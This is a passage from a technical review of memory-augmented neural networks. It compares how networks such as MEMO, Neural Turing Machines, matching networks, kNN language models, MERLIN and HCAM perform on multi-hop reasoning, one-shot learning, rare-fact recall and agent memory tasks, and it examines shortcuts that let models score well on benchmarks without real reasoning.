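| Sequence | Question | End-to-end memory network | Differentiable neural computer | Universal Transformer | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
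| A–B–C | A–C | 61.0 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 98.3 |
| A–B–C–D | A–D | 48.6 | 58.6 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| A–B–C–D–E | A–E | 48.3 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 84.5 |

A random choice between the two candidates would be right half the time, so the other networks had learned little or nothing about the longer connections. They could still find a stored pair, answering at least 84 per cent of the direct questions correctly at every length, but they could not combine pairs.

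The distance between the images explains only part of this. The differentiable neural computer answered 96.9 per cent of A–C questions correctly when the sequences had three images, but only 49.4 per cent when they had four, even though A and C were just as close. The longer sequences put more pairs in the memory and mixed easier questions with harder ones, which seems to have prevented the network from learning any inference. MEMO's accuracy on five-image sequences also varied little with distance, from 87.3 per cent for A–C to 84.5 per cent for A–E.

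MEMO's scores are averages over its five best settings, while the other networks' scores come from their best runs, so the choice of runs does not favour MEMO in this comparison.

On three-image sequences, MEMO learned to answer in three hops, while the differentiable neural computer needed ten extra processing steps to reach similar accuracy. In one example, MEMO's first hop retrieved the pair with the cue. The second hop put most of its weight on the pair with the right answer and a little on the pair with the wrong candidate. Another trained copy was equally accurate with seven hops but used several of them on the same slot, much as the end-to-end network did in the story about the milk.

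High accuracy on A–C questions required both separate storage and the attention mechanism. Accuracy was 57.6 per cent with neither, 73.3 per cent with separate storage alone (though this varied widely between runs), 52.8 per cent with the attention mechanism alone, and 97.6 per cent with both. The attention mechanism rescales the query after each hop, so the gain did not come simply from reading the memory more often.

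MEMO's advantage was less consistent on shortest-path problems. The researchers used random graphs of 20 points and asked for the points along a three-step path. With three links from each point, the differentiable neural computer found the first point in 97 per cent of cases and MEMO in 94.4 per cent. With five links from each point, which created more routes to consider, the differentiable neural computer's accuracy fell to 30 per cent and MEMO's to 69.2 per cent.

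Lampinen and colleagues later tested HCAM on the three-image version. It performed about as well as MEMO and better than the Universal Transformer, and they suggest that keeping each pair of images together as a chunk helped. This is a good result for a more general design, but the differentiable neural computer had also done well on three-image sequences. The longer sequences would have been a better test of whether searching by chunks supports inference.

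### Can a network learn to search from answers alone?

In a paper they submitted to a 2019 conference and then withdrew, Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett tested whether memory networks learn multi-hop reasoning. They used bAbI and WikiHop, a set of questions meant to require facts from several documents. According to Šuster, Sushil and Daelemans (2019), in *Why can't memory networks read effectively?*, Chen and Durrett concluded that these networks have great difficulty learning multi-hop reasoning from answers alone. They then trained the attention weights directly to show the network where to look, but it still performed far worse than other models.

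The poor result with guided attention suggests that the network may have trouble using the facts it retrieves, as well as finding them. This is somewhat at odds with the results of the 2015 winner-takes-all network, which made no mistakes on bAbI stories with two or three supporting facts when its training data marked those facts. But that network combined facts differently and retrieved one sentence at a time instead of a blend of several.

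MEMO's results partly address the criticism. It learned to connect images four pairs apart although its training data never marked the pairs it needed, so training on correct answers alone can be enough. But this required changing how the memory stores items and how the network reads them. Banino and colleagues also tested MEMO only on artificial tasks, not on WikiHop or other ordinary text, where the same fact can be worded in many ways.

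Šuster and colleagues found that a plain memory network struggled even with questions that need a single read. Their main test had about 100,000 questions based on medical case reports. Each question is a sentence with a gap, and the answer is a medical problem, test or treatment named in the report. The memory held a five-word window around each candidate answer.

The memory network scored 16.8 on F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Choosing whichever candidate appeared most often in the report scored 19.0, and the best of the other neural networks scored 52.8. The memory network fitted its training data well, so its low score came from generalizing poorly to new reports.

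One cause was the output layer, which had separate weights for each of about 567,000 possible answers. Around 60 per cent of the answers to the questions set aside for tuning had never been answers in training, so the network could not have learned when to choose them. Šuster and colleagues changed the network to choose the candidate in the best-matching window instead, which it can do without having seen the answer before, and the score rose to 34.7.

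The other cause was that the read blended many windows together. In a version that replaced the candidates' names with numbered symbols, the best-matching window received only 1.6 per cent of the attention on average, so the result was close to an average of the whole report. This version scored 18.1, and passing on only the best window raised the score to 36.8. In another variant, where the output layer received the identity of the candidate with the best match, removing the blended read improved the score by a further two points.

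The blur comes partly from the scoring formula, a softmax over cosine similarities without a key strength β. In a memory of 300 windows, the size Šuster and colleagues set, a perfect match would get only 2.4 per cent of the weight even if every other window pointed the opposite way. Still, a better formula may not have been enough, because the researchers also tried learned scoring functions and saw no reliable improvement.

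Šuster and colleagues acknowledge that these results apply to a basic memory network with simple word averages. The differentiable neural computer can sharpen its reads, and MEMO learns how to combine the items in a slot. The study is therefore better evidence against the basic design than against external memory in general, but it shows that a network can have the right passage in memory and still fail to retrieve it.

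### Answering without reasoning

Models can also score well on multi-hop questions without combining facts. Chen and Durrett, in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), tested models that consider each sentence separately, so they cannot combine facts from two sentences. These models still correctly answered many questions in WikiHop and in HotpotQA, another set designed to require several facts. For example, a question might be meant to make a model find a person's home town and then the country it is in, but if the text mentions only one country, the model can answer without finding the town.

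Some questions can be answered without the text. Šuster and colleagues tested their memory network on the Children's Book Test, in which a model reads 20 sentences from a story and chooses one of ten words to fill a gap in the next sentence. They compared it with a model given only that sentence.

| Missing word | Memory network with the story | Model without the story |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 44.5% | 43.1% |
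| Common noun | 48.2% | 45.3% |
| Verb | 67.5% | 67.2% |
| Preposition | 63.2% | 63.5% |

The memory network gained almost nothing from its memory. Another network gained 24 points on the names when it could read the stories, so the stories contain useful information. A score of 67 per cent on the verbs might have looked like successful reading if the researchers had not tested a model without the story. In WikiMovies, a model that read nothing also answered more than half the questions.

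The short list of candidates also raises scores. The medical test had an average of 112 candidates per report. When Šuster and colleagues cut these to ten and tested only on answers that had appeared in training, the network's score rose from 25.0 to 57.5, although its reading ability had not improved.

Templates create another shortcut because they can reveal what kind of question a network faces. In *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues examined a memory network on stories based on psychological tests of whether people understand what others believe. In one well-known test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the question is where the owner will look for it. Burns and colleagues concluded that the network succeeded by recognizing the type of task, which also explained why it failed on some test questions. A network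 that recognizes a false-belief story can learn to name the object's first location without tracking what anyone saw.

bAbI has the same kind of regular structure, so a low error there is weak evidence of a general ability to reason. The Universal Transformer got only 0.29 per cent of the bAbI questions wrong, yet the same design, trained on paired associative inference, did no better than guessing on the most distant images in sequences of four or more. A version of MEMO without separate storage shows a similar contrast. It solved 17 of the 20 bAbI types but answered only 52.8 per cent of the A–C questions correctly.

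The full MEMO solved all 20 types in its best run, with an error of 0.21 per cent. By 2020, therefore, bAbI could show almost no further improvement. It is even less useful for testing the language models of 2025 and 2026, which may have seen the stories and the code that generates them in training, since both have been public for years. Researchers can generate new stories with the code, but these follow the same templates.

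Tests that use new associations for each question are harder to answer from memory of the training data. Paired associative inference uses random pairs of photographs. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (Munkhdalai, Sordoni and colleagues, 2019) uses a code that splits the alphabet in half at random and matches each letter in one half with a letter in the other. The network receives a few strings with their translations, then has to translate a new string made of letters that appeared in them. The code changes every time, so the network has to infer it from the examples. But each letter needs only one lookup, so a network can pass this test without combining any facts.

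## Tests of learning from one example and of remembering rare events

One-shot learning means using something after seeing it only once. Gradient descent is poorly suited to this because a small step barely changes the weights, while steps large enough to store the new example can damage what the network has already learned. An external memory can store the example with a single write.

In some tests, the example and the question about it appear in the same short episode. In others, thousands of unrelated examples separate the two, which is closer to remembering a rare event.

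### New characters with shuffled labels

Many of these tests use Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each character drawn by 20 people. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) chose five characters for each episode and showed a network 50 drawings of them, one at a time. The network had to give each drawing one of five labels.

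The labels changed from episode to episode, so the network could not store the answers in its weights. The correct label also arrived one step late, together with the next drawing, so the network could not copy it. It had to hold the drawing until the label came, store the two together, and retrieve them when the same character appeared again. Even a perfect network would have to guess the first time it saw a character, but it would be right every time after that.

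The network was a Neural Turing Machine with an LSTM controller, 128 slots and a new write rule. The order of the drawings doesn't matter, so the new rule leaves out the original machine's steps between neighbouring slots. It writes to the least used slot or to the one the controller has just read. To find the least used slot, the memory tracks each slot's usage u:

u ← 0.99 u + w(read) + w(write)

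A learned gate g, between 0 and 1, then divides the next write between the two places:

w(write) = g · w(previous read) + (1 − g) · w(least used)

Suppose three slots have usages of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.05, and the last read gave them weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With g = 0.1, the write weights are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9, so the new entry goes mostly into the third slot, which the memory clears before writing. With g = 0.9, the write weights are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.1, so most of the new content is added to the first slot. This is useful if that slot holds an earlier drawing of the same character.

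After 100,000 training episodes, Santoro and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on characters it had never seen. The table gives the percentage of correct labels according to how often a character had appeared in the episode:

| | First time | Second time | Fifth time | Tenth time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.5 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |

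Random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. People and the memory network did better even the first time a character appeared, apparently because a drawing that matches nothing in memory is probably a new character, which rules out the labels already in use.

The comparison with people is rough. Nine people each did a practice run and two scored runs. They saw one drawing at a time and typed a digit from 1 to 5, with no time limit. They then saw the correct answer for two seconds before the next drawing appeared. They could not take notes or look back. The human score for second appearances therefore comes from at most 90 answers, given by people who had practised once, whereas the network had trained on 100,000 episodes. The test also depends heavily on remembering arbitrary pairings, and people can keep only a handful in mind. With 15 characters, people found the task so difficult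 and discouraging that the researchers could not collect enough data.

The LSTM is a better comparison because it had the same training as the memory network. Santoro and colleagues also ran a harder version with up to 15 characters per episode and random five-letter labels such as "ecdba", which are almost impossible to guess.

| Percentage correct with up to 15 characters | Second time | Tenth time |
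|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.2 | 12.7 |
| Nearest stored drawing | 32.7 | 60.0 |
| External memory, controller without a recurrent state | 12.8 | 43.4 |
| External memory, LSTM controller, original access rules | 35.4 | 88.4 |
| External memory, LSTM controller, new write rule | 62.6 | 95.3 |

The new write rule made the most difference when the network had seen a character only once. Even with an external memory, the version whose controller had no recurrent state did poorly, probably because such a controller cannot retain a drawing until its label arrives.

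The nearest-drawing method stored every example perfectly, so its errors came from how it compared drawings. It used features from a network trained to reproduce images, and these were evidently poor keys for telling characters apart.

Santoro and colleagues normally wiped the memory after each episode. When they didn't, the network learned five-character episodes much more slowly, because the memory still held characters with labels that were no longer valid. But with ten characters and 75 drawings per episode, the network did about as well as it did with wiping. They did not explain the difference. A memory that has to keep rare events for a long time can't be wiped after each episode.

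### Matching without a lasting store

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, removed the need to write anything. Their network receives a small set of labelled examples all at once and compares a new image x with each of them:

y = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

The weights a(x, xᵢ) come from a softmax over cosine similarities, so this is a soft key-value read, with the example images as keys and their labels yᵢ as values. Each problem has new examples, and only the network's trained parameters carry over. Vinyals and colleagues trained the network on many small problems of the same kind as the test, so gradient descent shaped the image vectors for matching.

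Given one labelled drawing of each new character, Matching Networks was right 98.1 per cent of the time with five characters and 93.8 per cent with 20. Santoro and colleagues' network scored 82.8 per cent with five characters, but it received plain lists of pixels, whereas Matching Networks used a convolutional network, which is designed for images. Matching Networks also had all the examples and labels at once, which makes the problem easier. An ordinary convolutional classifier with no one-shot training scored 80.0 per cent by choosing the most similar example. High scores on Omniglot are therefore largely evidence of good image vectors.

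The network did less well on other material. On small colour photographs with five classes, versions of the network were 41 to 47 per cent accurate, while versions of the ordinary classifier, using cosine or softmax matching, were 36 to 38 per cent accurate. On larger photographs of randomly chosen new classes, the network scored 93.2 per cent and an ordinary classifier scored 87.6. When all the new classes were breeds of dog, the network scored 58.8 per cent and the classifier 59.8. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that training on unrelated classes had not prepared the network for such fine distinctions.

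"Matching Networks for One Shot Learning" also tested whether its network could choose which of five words filled a gap in a sentence after seeing one example sentence for each word. The network was right 32.4 per cent of the time, while a language model that had trained on all the words reached 72.8 per cent. The method needs more computation as the set of examples grows, because the network compares each new input with all of them.

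### A memory that is never wiped

A translation system may see "Dostoevsky" too rarely to learn that the German spelling is "Dostojewski". For such cases, *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduces a memory that persists throughout training and use. Each slot holds a key, a value (a class or a word) and an age. The network scales its query to length 1, finds the most similar key, and returns that key's value.

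Because this is a winner-takes-all read, it gives no gradient for choosing a better slot. Kaiser and colleagues therefore add a loss that compares the closest key with the correct value, k(right), and the closest key with any other value, k(wrong):

loss = max(0, q · k(wrong) − q · k(right) + 0.1)

The loss is zero once the right key scores at least 0.1 higher than the wrong one. Calculating it requires the correct answer.

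The memory writes different things depending on whether its answer was correct. Suppose it holds the keys (1, 0) for "duck", (0, 1) for "cup" and (−1, 0) for "lamp", the oldest entry.

- **A correct answer.** A picture of a duck produces the query (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8 with "duck" and 0.6 with "cup". The memory returns "duck", and the loss is zero because 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 is negative. The memory then averages the query with the duck's key and rescales the result to length 1, which gives (0.95, 0.32). It also resets the slot's age to zero.
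- **An incorrect answer.** An unusual picture of a duck produces the query (0.28, 0.96), which scores 0.57 with "duck" and 0.96 with "cup". The memory returns "cup", and the loss is 0.96 − 0.57 + 0.1 = 0.49. The memory then overwrites its oldest slot with the query as the key and "duck" as the value. It now has two keys for "duck" and has lost "lamp".

Averaging lets many similar examples share a slot, which leaves room for unusual ones. Overwriting the oldest slot is riskier, because it can erase a rare entry that has gone unused for a long time. But each update resets the age of only one slot, so an entry becomes the oldest only after the memory has updated all the others. With half a million slots, an entry should last for at least about half a million updates.

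On Omniglot, the memory reached 98.4 per cent accuracy when choosing among five characters and 95.0 per cent among 20, slightly higher than Matching Networks. Matching Networks scored almost as well without keeping examples from earlier problems, so the result is little evidence that a lasting store helps. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that Omniglot is too small to benefit from such a store, and they designed a task that does benefit.

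In this task, a fixed random function assigns an output number to each number from 2 to 16,000. The network receives a string of As and Bs with one of these numbers in the middle, written as seven digits in base 4. It has to copy the letters and replace the number with its assigned output, such as 1982 with 3726. The function has no pattern, so the network has to remember each pair. It also has to ignore the letters when it searches its memory, because the same number can reappear with different letters around it.

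| Network | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM network with attention | 0.9% | 35.2% |
| Extended Neural GPU, a recurrent convolutional network | 12.2% | 71.3% |

These are the percentages of test strings that each network got completely right. The LSTM network without the memory had learned all its training strings, so its weights had enough capacity. But it failed when familiar numbers appeared among new letters. The 40,000 training strings contained each number about 2.5 times on average. If the training program was equally likely to draw each number, about 8 per cent of them never came up, so even a perfect memory would score only about 92 per cent.

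### What average scores hide

Kaiser and colleagues also added their memory to Google's translation system and tested it on English-to-German translation. They used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The system could now translate "Dostoevsky", but its average score barely changed, from 23.25 to 23.29.

To test learning from new examples, the system first received the even-numbered test sentences with their translations and was then tested on the odd-numbered ones. The memory could change during this process, while the weights stayed fixed. Neighbouring sentences often had related content because they came from the same paragraphs. The score rose from 23.16 to 23.60. This shows that the memory can learn something useful after training, but not whether the gain came from rare words.

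The score rose to 31.11 when Kaiser and colleagues put the whole test set in the memory, which they say they did only to test and debug the system. The memory already held the correct translation of every test sentence, so this result is only a check that the memory works.

Even a perfect memory for rare events can have little effect on average accuracy. If one word in a thousand is rare and a system always gets these words wrong, a memory that fixed all these errors would raise overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A change that slightly lowered accuracy on common words could cancel that gain. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that one-shot learning needs its own measures.

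### Keeping old tasks while learning new ones

A lasting memory can also keep a network from overwriting common knowledge. In *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues trained a language model on several datasets, one after another, without giving it any signal when the dataset changed. They stored each training example under a key produced by a separate copy of BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text.

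The model used these examples in two ways. After every 10,000 new examples, it trained again on 100 random old ones, which is called replay. To answer a question, it retrieved the 32 most similar examples, took 30 steps of gradient descent on them, answered with the adjusted weights, and then discarded the adjustment. The retrieved examples therefore changed the weights temporarily instead of entering the network as a vector.

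| Method | Text classification, accuracy | Question answering, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18.4 | 53.1 |
| Replay only | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Temporary adjustment only | 68.8 | 60.3 |
| Both, with random examples for the adjustment | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Both, with similar examples for the adjustment | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| Training on all the datasets mixed together | 73.6 | 67.8 |

On classification, a model that learned the datasets in sequence without a memory scored 55 points lower than one trained on them mixed together. The full method recovered about 95 per cent of this loss when it retrieved similar examples and about 72 per cent when it retrieved random ones. The keys also had to stay fixed, because if the key network kept training, old keys no longer matched new queries. In preliminary tests, a version that kept training it did only slightly better than one that retrieved examples at random.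 Even fixed keys sometimes missed relevant examples that were worded differently. For example, a question about the name of Bohemond's nephew did not retrieve "who was the nephew of Leopold".

Storing a random 10 per cent of the examples reduced classification accuracy by only three points, to 67.6 per cent. This works because the datasets contain many similar examples, so the memory can omit most of them. It would work badly for rare events, since an example that occurs once would have a 90 per cent chance of never being stored.

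### A store of every word in a text

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, gave a language model a much larger store. For every position in a text, the key is the vector that the model computes from the preceding words, and the value is the next word. Unlike trained lookup layers, this store requires no further training. To predict a word, the model finds the 1,024 nearest keys, turns their distances into probabilities for the stored words, and mixes these with its own prediction:

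p = λ p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) p(model)

On Wikipedia text, the best λ was 0.25. With a store of 103 million words, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty, and a value of 16 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 16 words. Adding a second cache of recent words from the test document lowered perplexity to 15.79.

The store could replace some training. A model trained on 100 million words or word pieces had a perplexity of 19.59, compared with 15.17 for one trained on about 3 billion. Giving the first model a store built from the 3 billion lowered its perplexity to 13.73. Keeping text outside the weights also helped much more than memorizing it in them. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model until it had memorized its training text, then mixed its predictions with those of the original model. This lowered perplexity by only 0.1, while the external store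 lowered it by 1.9.

Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the store was especially helpful for rare patterns, such as names and facts. In one example, the model had to continue a passage about an early New Zealand rugby team that had made "a significant impact on the". The store contained a sentence about the same team and gave the correct word, "development", a probability of 0.998, compared with the model's 0.124. But they found such examples by looking at cases where the store had done much better than the model, so the examples cannot show how often it helps with rare words.

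In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 XL with a nearest-neighbor store on a test set with extra rare material. The store lowered overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, but on average it made predictions worse for rare words, those that appeared in the store fewer than about 100,000 times.

| Word to predict | Times in the store | Probability from neighbours | Probability from the model | Mixture with λ = 0.25 |
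|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 0.247 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 0.447 |

The search often missed rare words even though the store contained them. When the correct word had fewer than ten entries, it was absent from all 1,024 neighbours more than half the time. The keys for a rare word were widely scattered, and their nearest neighbours usually belonged to other words. Compressing the keys to save space distorted the keys of rare words more than those of common words, although these errors were only weakly related to the loss in accuracy.

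Kaiser and colleagues trained their network to place each query near a key with the correct value, whereas the nearest-neighbour language model searches its memory using vectors trained only to predict the next word. This may explain some of the difference in results, but the two studies used different tasks, and neither compared the two methods.

### Learning from examples in the context

Large transformers can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. As in Matching Networks, the examples are available only while they are in the input. The transformers acquire this ability from ordinary text, without training on shuffled labels. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues used Omniglot to find out why.

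Each training sequence had eight labeled drawings of characters, followed by another drawing to identify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could learn the labels in its weights or find them in the sequence. To see which it did, the researchers tested it on new characters with temporary labels, and on familiar characters that were not among the eight labeled drawings.

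Networks learned to use the sequence when characters came in bursts, appearing several times in one sequence, and when there were many different characters, each rare. In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, while learning in the weights got worse. Similarly, a rare name in a news article may appear several times on one page and then not again for a long time.

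At first, no network was good at both kinds of learning. This changed when a few characters were common and most were rare, with frequencies given by

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

Here x is a character's rank, from most common to rarest. With α = 1, which is close to the value for words in natural languages, the 1,000th character appears a thousandth as often as the first. At this value, the network learned the ten most common characters in its weights and could still learn new ones from the sequence. It did not memorize the rare characters at any value of α. The long tail of rare items therefore seems to lead a network to learn to use its context, but it doesn't ensure that the weights store those items.

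Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never did better than chance at in-context learning on these data. The LSTM in Santoro and colleagues' test did learn to use earlier examples to some extent, but only after training on shuffled labels, which it could not predict without those examples.

In-context learning can also fade during training as the model comes to rely on what is stored in its weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this in two-layer transformers, again with Omniglot. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also reports that in-context learning rises and then gradually declines in Chan and colleagues' set-up. Adding layers during training, or applying the same layers repeatedly, favoured learning from context, though repeating layers could weaken learning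 in the weights.

A lasting memory store can supply examples that are no longer in the context. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that retrieving a past experience lets a model reason about it in new ways, even if the relevant detail wasn't useful when the model first saw it.

### Can language models recall rare facts?

Language models still get many rare facts wrong, and researchers have often attributed this to a lack of capacity in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail to store these facts or store them but fail to retrieve them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without access to outside sources.

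To test storage, the researchers gave a model the original passage up to the missing fact and asked it to complete the passage or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and two directions. For example, they might ask where a band first played and which band first played there. A model had to answer all four versions correctly more than half the time.

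The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this measure. But they could not recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without first working through intermediate reasoning. The gap was largest for facts from rarely visited pages, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled without reasoning |
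|---|---|---|
| Most visited fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least visited fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

Reasoning before answering raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least visited pages and 11.3 points for the most visited. It helped much less often when the model had failed the storage test, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. A rare fact can therefore be stored in a model's weights but hard to retrieve, much like the rare words in Nishida and colleagues' external store.

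Page visits are an imperfect measure of rarity, since a fact on a little-read page may appear many times in training data. Calderon and colleagues also note that facts on Wikipedia are relatively prominent. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) takes its 1,094 questions from more obscure web pages. Sources sometimes disagree about such facts, so the paper tests whether a model can recall the different verified accounts, in addition to testing whether it can recall a single answer.

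## Tests with agents that must act on what they remember

In the supervised tests, a program chose what the network saw and gave it the correct answer to every question. An agent that learns from reward gets much less help. If it chooses the wrong box in the box task, the lack of a reward doesn't show whether it failed to encode the duck, searched for the wrong entry, or found the right entry and walked to the wrong box.

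An agent's experience also depends on its own actions. Early in training it may rarely reach a box, so it rarely gets feedback on what it stored. An agent that sees 15 frames a second takes in 5,400 frames in six minutes. Its reward may depend on one of them, and nothing marks the observations that will matter later.

### Storing how well each action turned out

An agent can avoid some of these difficulties by storing the outcomes of its actions. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, gave an agent a separate key-value memory for each action available in a video game. The key is a vector that a convolutional network computes from the current picture. The value estimates the return, which is the total reward that follows the action, with later rewards counting for less:

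Q = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γ⁹⁹ rₜ₊₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰ max Q(sₜ₊₁₀₀)

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is 0.99. The last term is the memory's best estimate for the state the agent reached 100 steps later.

To estimate an action's return, the agent finds the 50 stored keys nearest to the current one and averages their values, with weights proportional to 1/(d² + 0.001), where d is the distance between keys. Suppose there are only three neighbours, with squared distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 and stored returns of 8, 2 and 0. Their weights are 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07, so the estimate is about 6.3. The agent does this for every action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

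The agent stores every step, so it doesn't have to learn what to write. A lucky move can therefore influence its decisions soon after the outcome is known, without many steps of gradient descent. Each action has its own memory of up to 500,000 entries. When a memory is full, the agent replaces the entry that has gone longest without appearing among the nearest neighbours.

Pritzel and colleagues tested the agent on 57 Atari games. They compared it with the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates returns from its weights alone, and with Prioritised Replay, a version of DQN that trains more often on informative experiences. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

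| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | Prioritised Replay | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| 10 million | 54.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 20 million | 72.0 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| 40 million | 83.3 | 89.0 | 52.7 |

The memory made early learning much faster, but after 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, Prioritised Replay had overtaken it. The quality of the keys also mattered. An earlier memory of this kind, which used random projections of the image as keys, scored only 61.9 at that point, although it also calculated its values differently.

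This agent would still fail the box task. Its key depends on the current picture, which is the same whichever box holds the duck, so the memory would return a mixture of past successes and failures. The Atari results show that a key-value memory can help an agent learn quickly from a few rewarding events, but not that an agent can act on something it saw earlier in the episode.

### Training a memory by prediction

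Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, tested delayed recall. They began with two agents that learned from reward alone, one with an LSTM and the other with an LSTM plus an external memory to which it added a vector at every step. Neither could learn the children's game of turning over cards to find matching pairs.

The agents failed at the card game even though gradients reached back through the whole episode. The failure therefore wasn't due to gradients that covered only a short stretch of recent steps, as it could be in many tasks. Wayne and colleagues concluded that reward is too indirect a signal for learning what to store.

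Their own agent, MERLIN, learns what to store by predicting its observations:

1. A predictor uses the memory and its recurrent state to predict a short summary of the next observation.
2. When the observation arrives, the predictor corrects this summary. The observation contains around 10,000 numbers and the summary z around 100.
3. Other networks try to reproduce the image, any text, the agent's movement, and its last action and reward from z. The training loss combines their errors with the gap between the predicted and corrected summaries.
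4. The agent stores z in a new row of memory.
5. The policy, which chooses the actions, can read the memory but not write to it. Only the policy learns from reward in the usual way.

The agent later adds a second part to each row, a weighted average of the summaries that came afterwards:

[zₜ, (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t′−t) zₜ′], summed over later steps t′

For example, this links a landmark to the goal that the agent found after passing it. In one test, the agent had to find out which objects gave it points and which took points away. Wayne and colleagues could predict an object's value with 93 per cent accuracy from the second part of the row that the agent wrote when it first approached the object.

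Like HCAM's reconstruction loss, this loss could miss a small but important object, so MERLIN is also trained to predict the return from z. The pixels that most affected this prediction were those that showed the goal object. The two aims need to be balanced, because too little weight on the return made z insensitive to reward, and too much made it lose sensory information.

One test closely resembles the problem of not knowing in advance which observations will matter. The agent collected apples in a maze with an unfamiliar object in each of two side rooms, then collected more apples in a long corridor. When it returned to the maze, the doors were closed, and it saw one of the two objects in a glass box. It had one chance to choose the room with that object. MERLIN learned to do this, while the agents trained by reward alone chose at random. As MERLIN's policy made its choice, it read most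 strongly from a memory stored when the agent first approached that object.

MERLIN's training passed gradients back through 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, which is shorter than the corridor phase. The longest task took six minutes. Wayne and colleagues also trained the reward-trained agent with external memory by passing gradients through ten times as many steps. This helped on a few tasks, but the agent still scored lower than MERLIN and needed much more training. An external memory lets an agent store observations, but the agent may also need a separate training signal to encode them well.

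### Dances, hidden objects and new words

HCAM, which searches summaries of chunks before searching the steps inside them, also depends on such a signal. Lampinen and colleagues used the same reconstruction loss to train the agents they compared it with, one using an LSTM and the other a version of Transformer-XL. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent made the right final choice.

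| Test | HCAM | Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dances, short delays | 99.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| Eight dances, short delays | 98.1 | 65.7 | 25.2 |
| Eight dances, long delays | 97.2 | 49.2 | 29.7 |
| Hidden objects, no delays | 96.7 | 82.2 | 33.2 |
| Hidden objects, long delays | 91.7 | 46.1 | 34.8 |
| New words after ten distractor tasks | 93.0 | 76.7 | 21.0 |
| Words from the first of four episodes | 82.8 | 49.3 | 19.8 |

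In the ballet task, the short delays between dances last 16 steps and the long ones 48. With eight dancers, an agent that guessed would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. All three agents could remember two dances, so the LSTM and Transformer-XL agents had learned what the task required. Those two agents had trouble when they had to remember and distinguish more dances.

Eight dances with short delays take about 240 steps, which fits within the Transformer-XL agent's attention window. The task therefore tests only that agent's short-term memory, by the measure proposed in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*. The agent still chose the wrong dancer a third of the time, so being able to attend to an observation is evidently not enough for an agent to find and use it.

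The hidden-object test is the box task. In its long-delay version, 30 seconds pass after each object drops out of sight. The LSTM agent did no better than guessing among the three boxes, even without delays. The agents in the table trained on a mixture of delays, so they could learn from the easier episodes first. When every training episode had long delays, HCAM still reached 82.9 per cent, while Transformer-XL fell to 31.1 per cent.

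In the word-learning test, the agent encounters three new objects in a simulated room and learns an invented name for each from a single exposure. It then does several distractor tasks, lifting familiar objects, before it is told to lift one of the new objects by name. Training episodes had at most two distractor tasks, so a test with ten goes well beyond what the agent had practised.

The last test in the table departs further from training. Lampinen and colleagues normally wiped the agent's memory at the end of each episode, so the agent never had to remember a word beyond one episode. For this test, they ran four episodes in a row without wiping the memory, then asked for an object from the first. HCAM chose correctly 82.8 per cent of the time, although it had learned and used other words in between. In a combined test, with two episodes and five distractor tasks in each, it scored 71.1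 per cent, compared with 48.7 for Transformer-XL.

The LSTM agent's scores on words are harder to interpret because it often ran out of time before reaching the final choice, and these episodes counted as failures. Its low scores therefore reflect slow or confused behaviour as well as forgetting.

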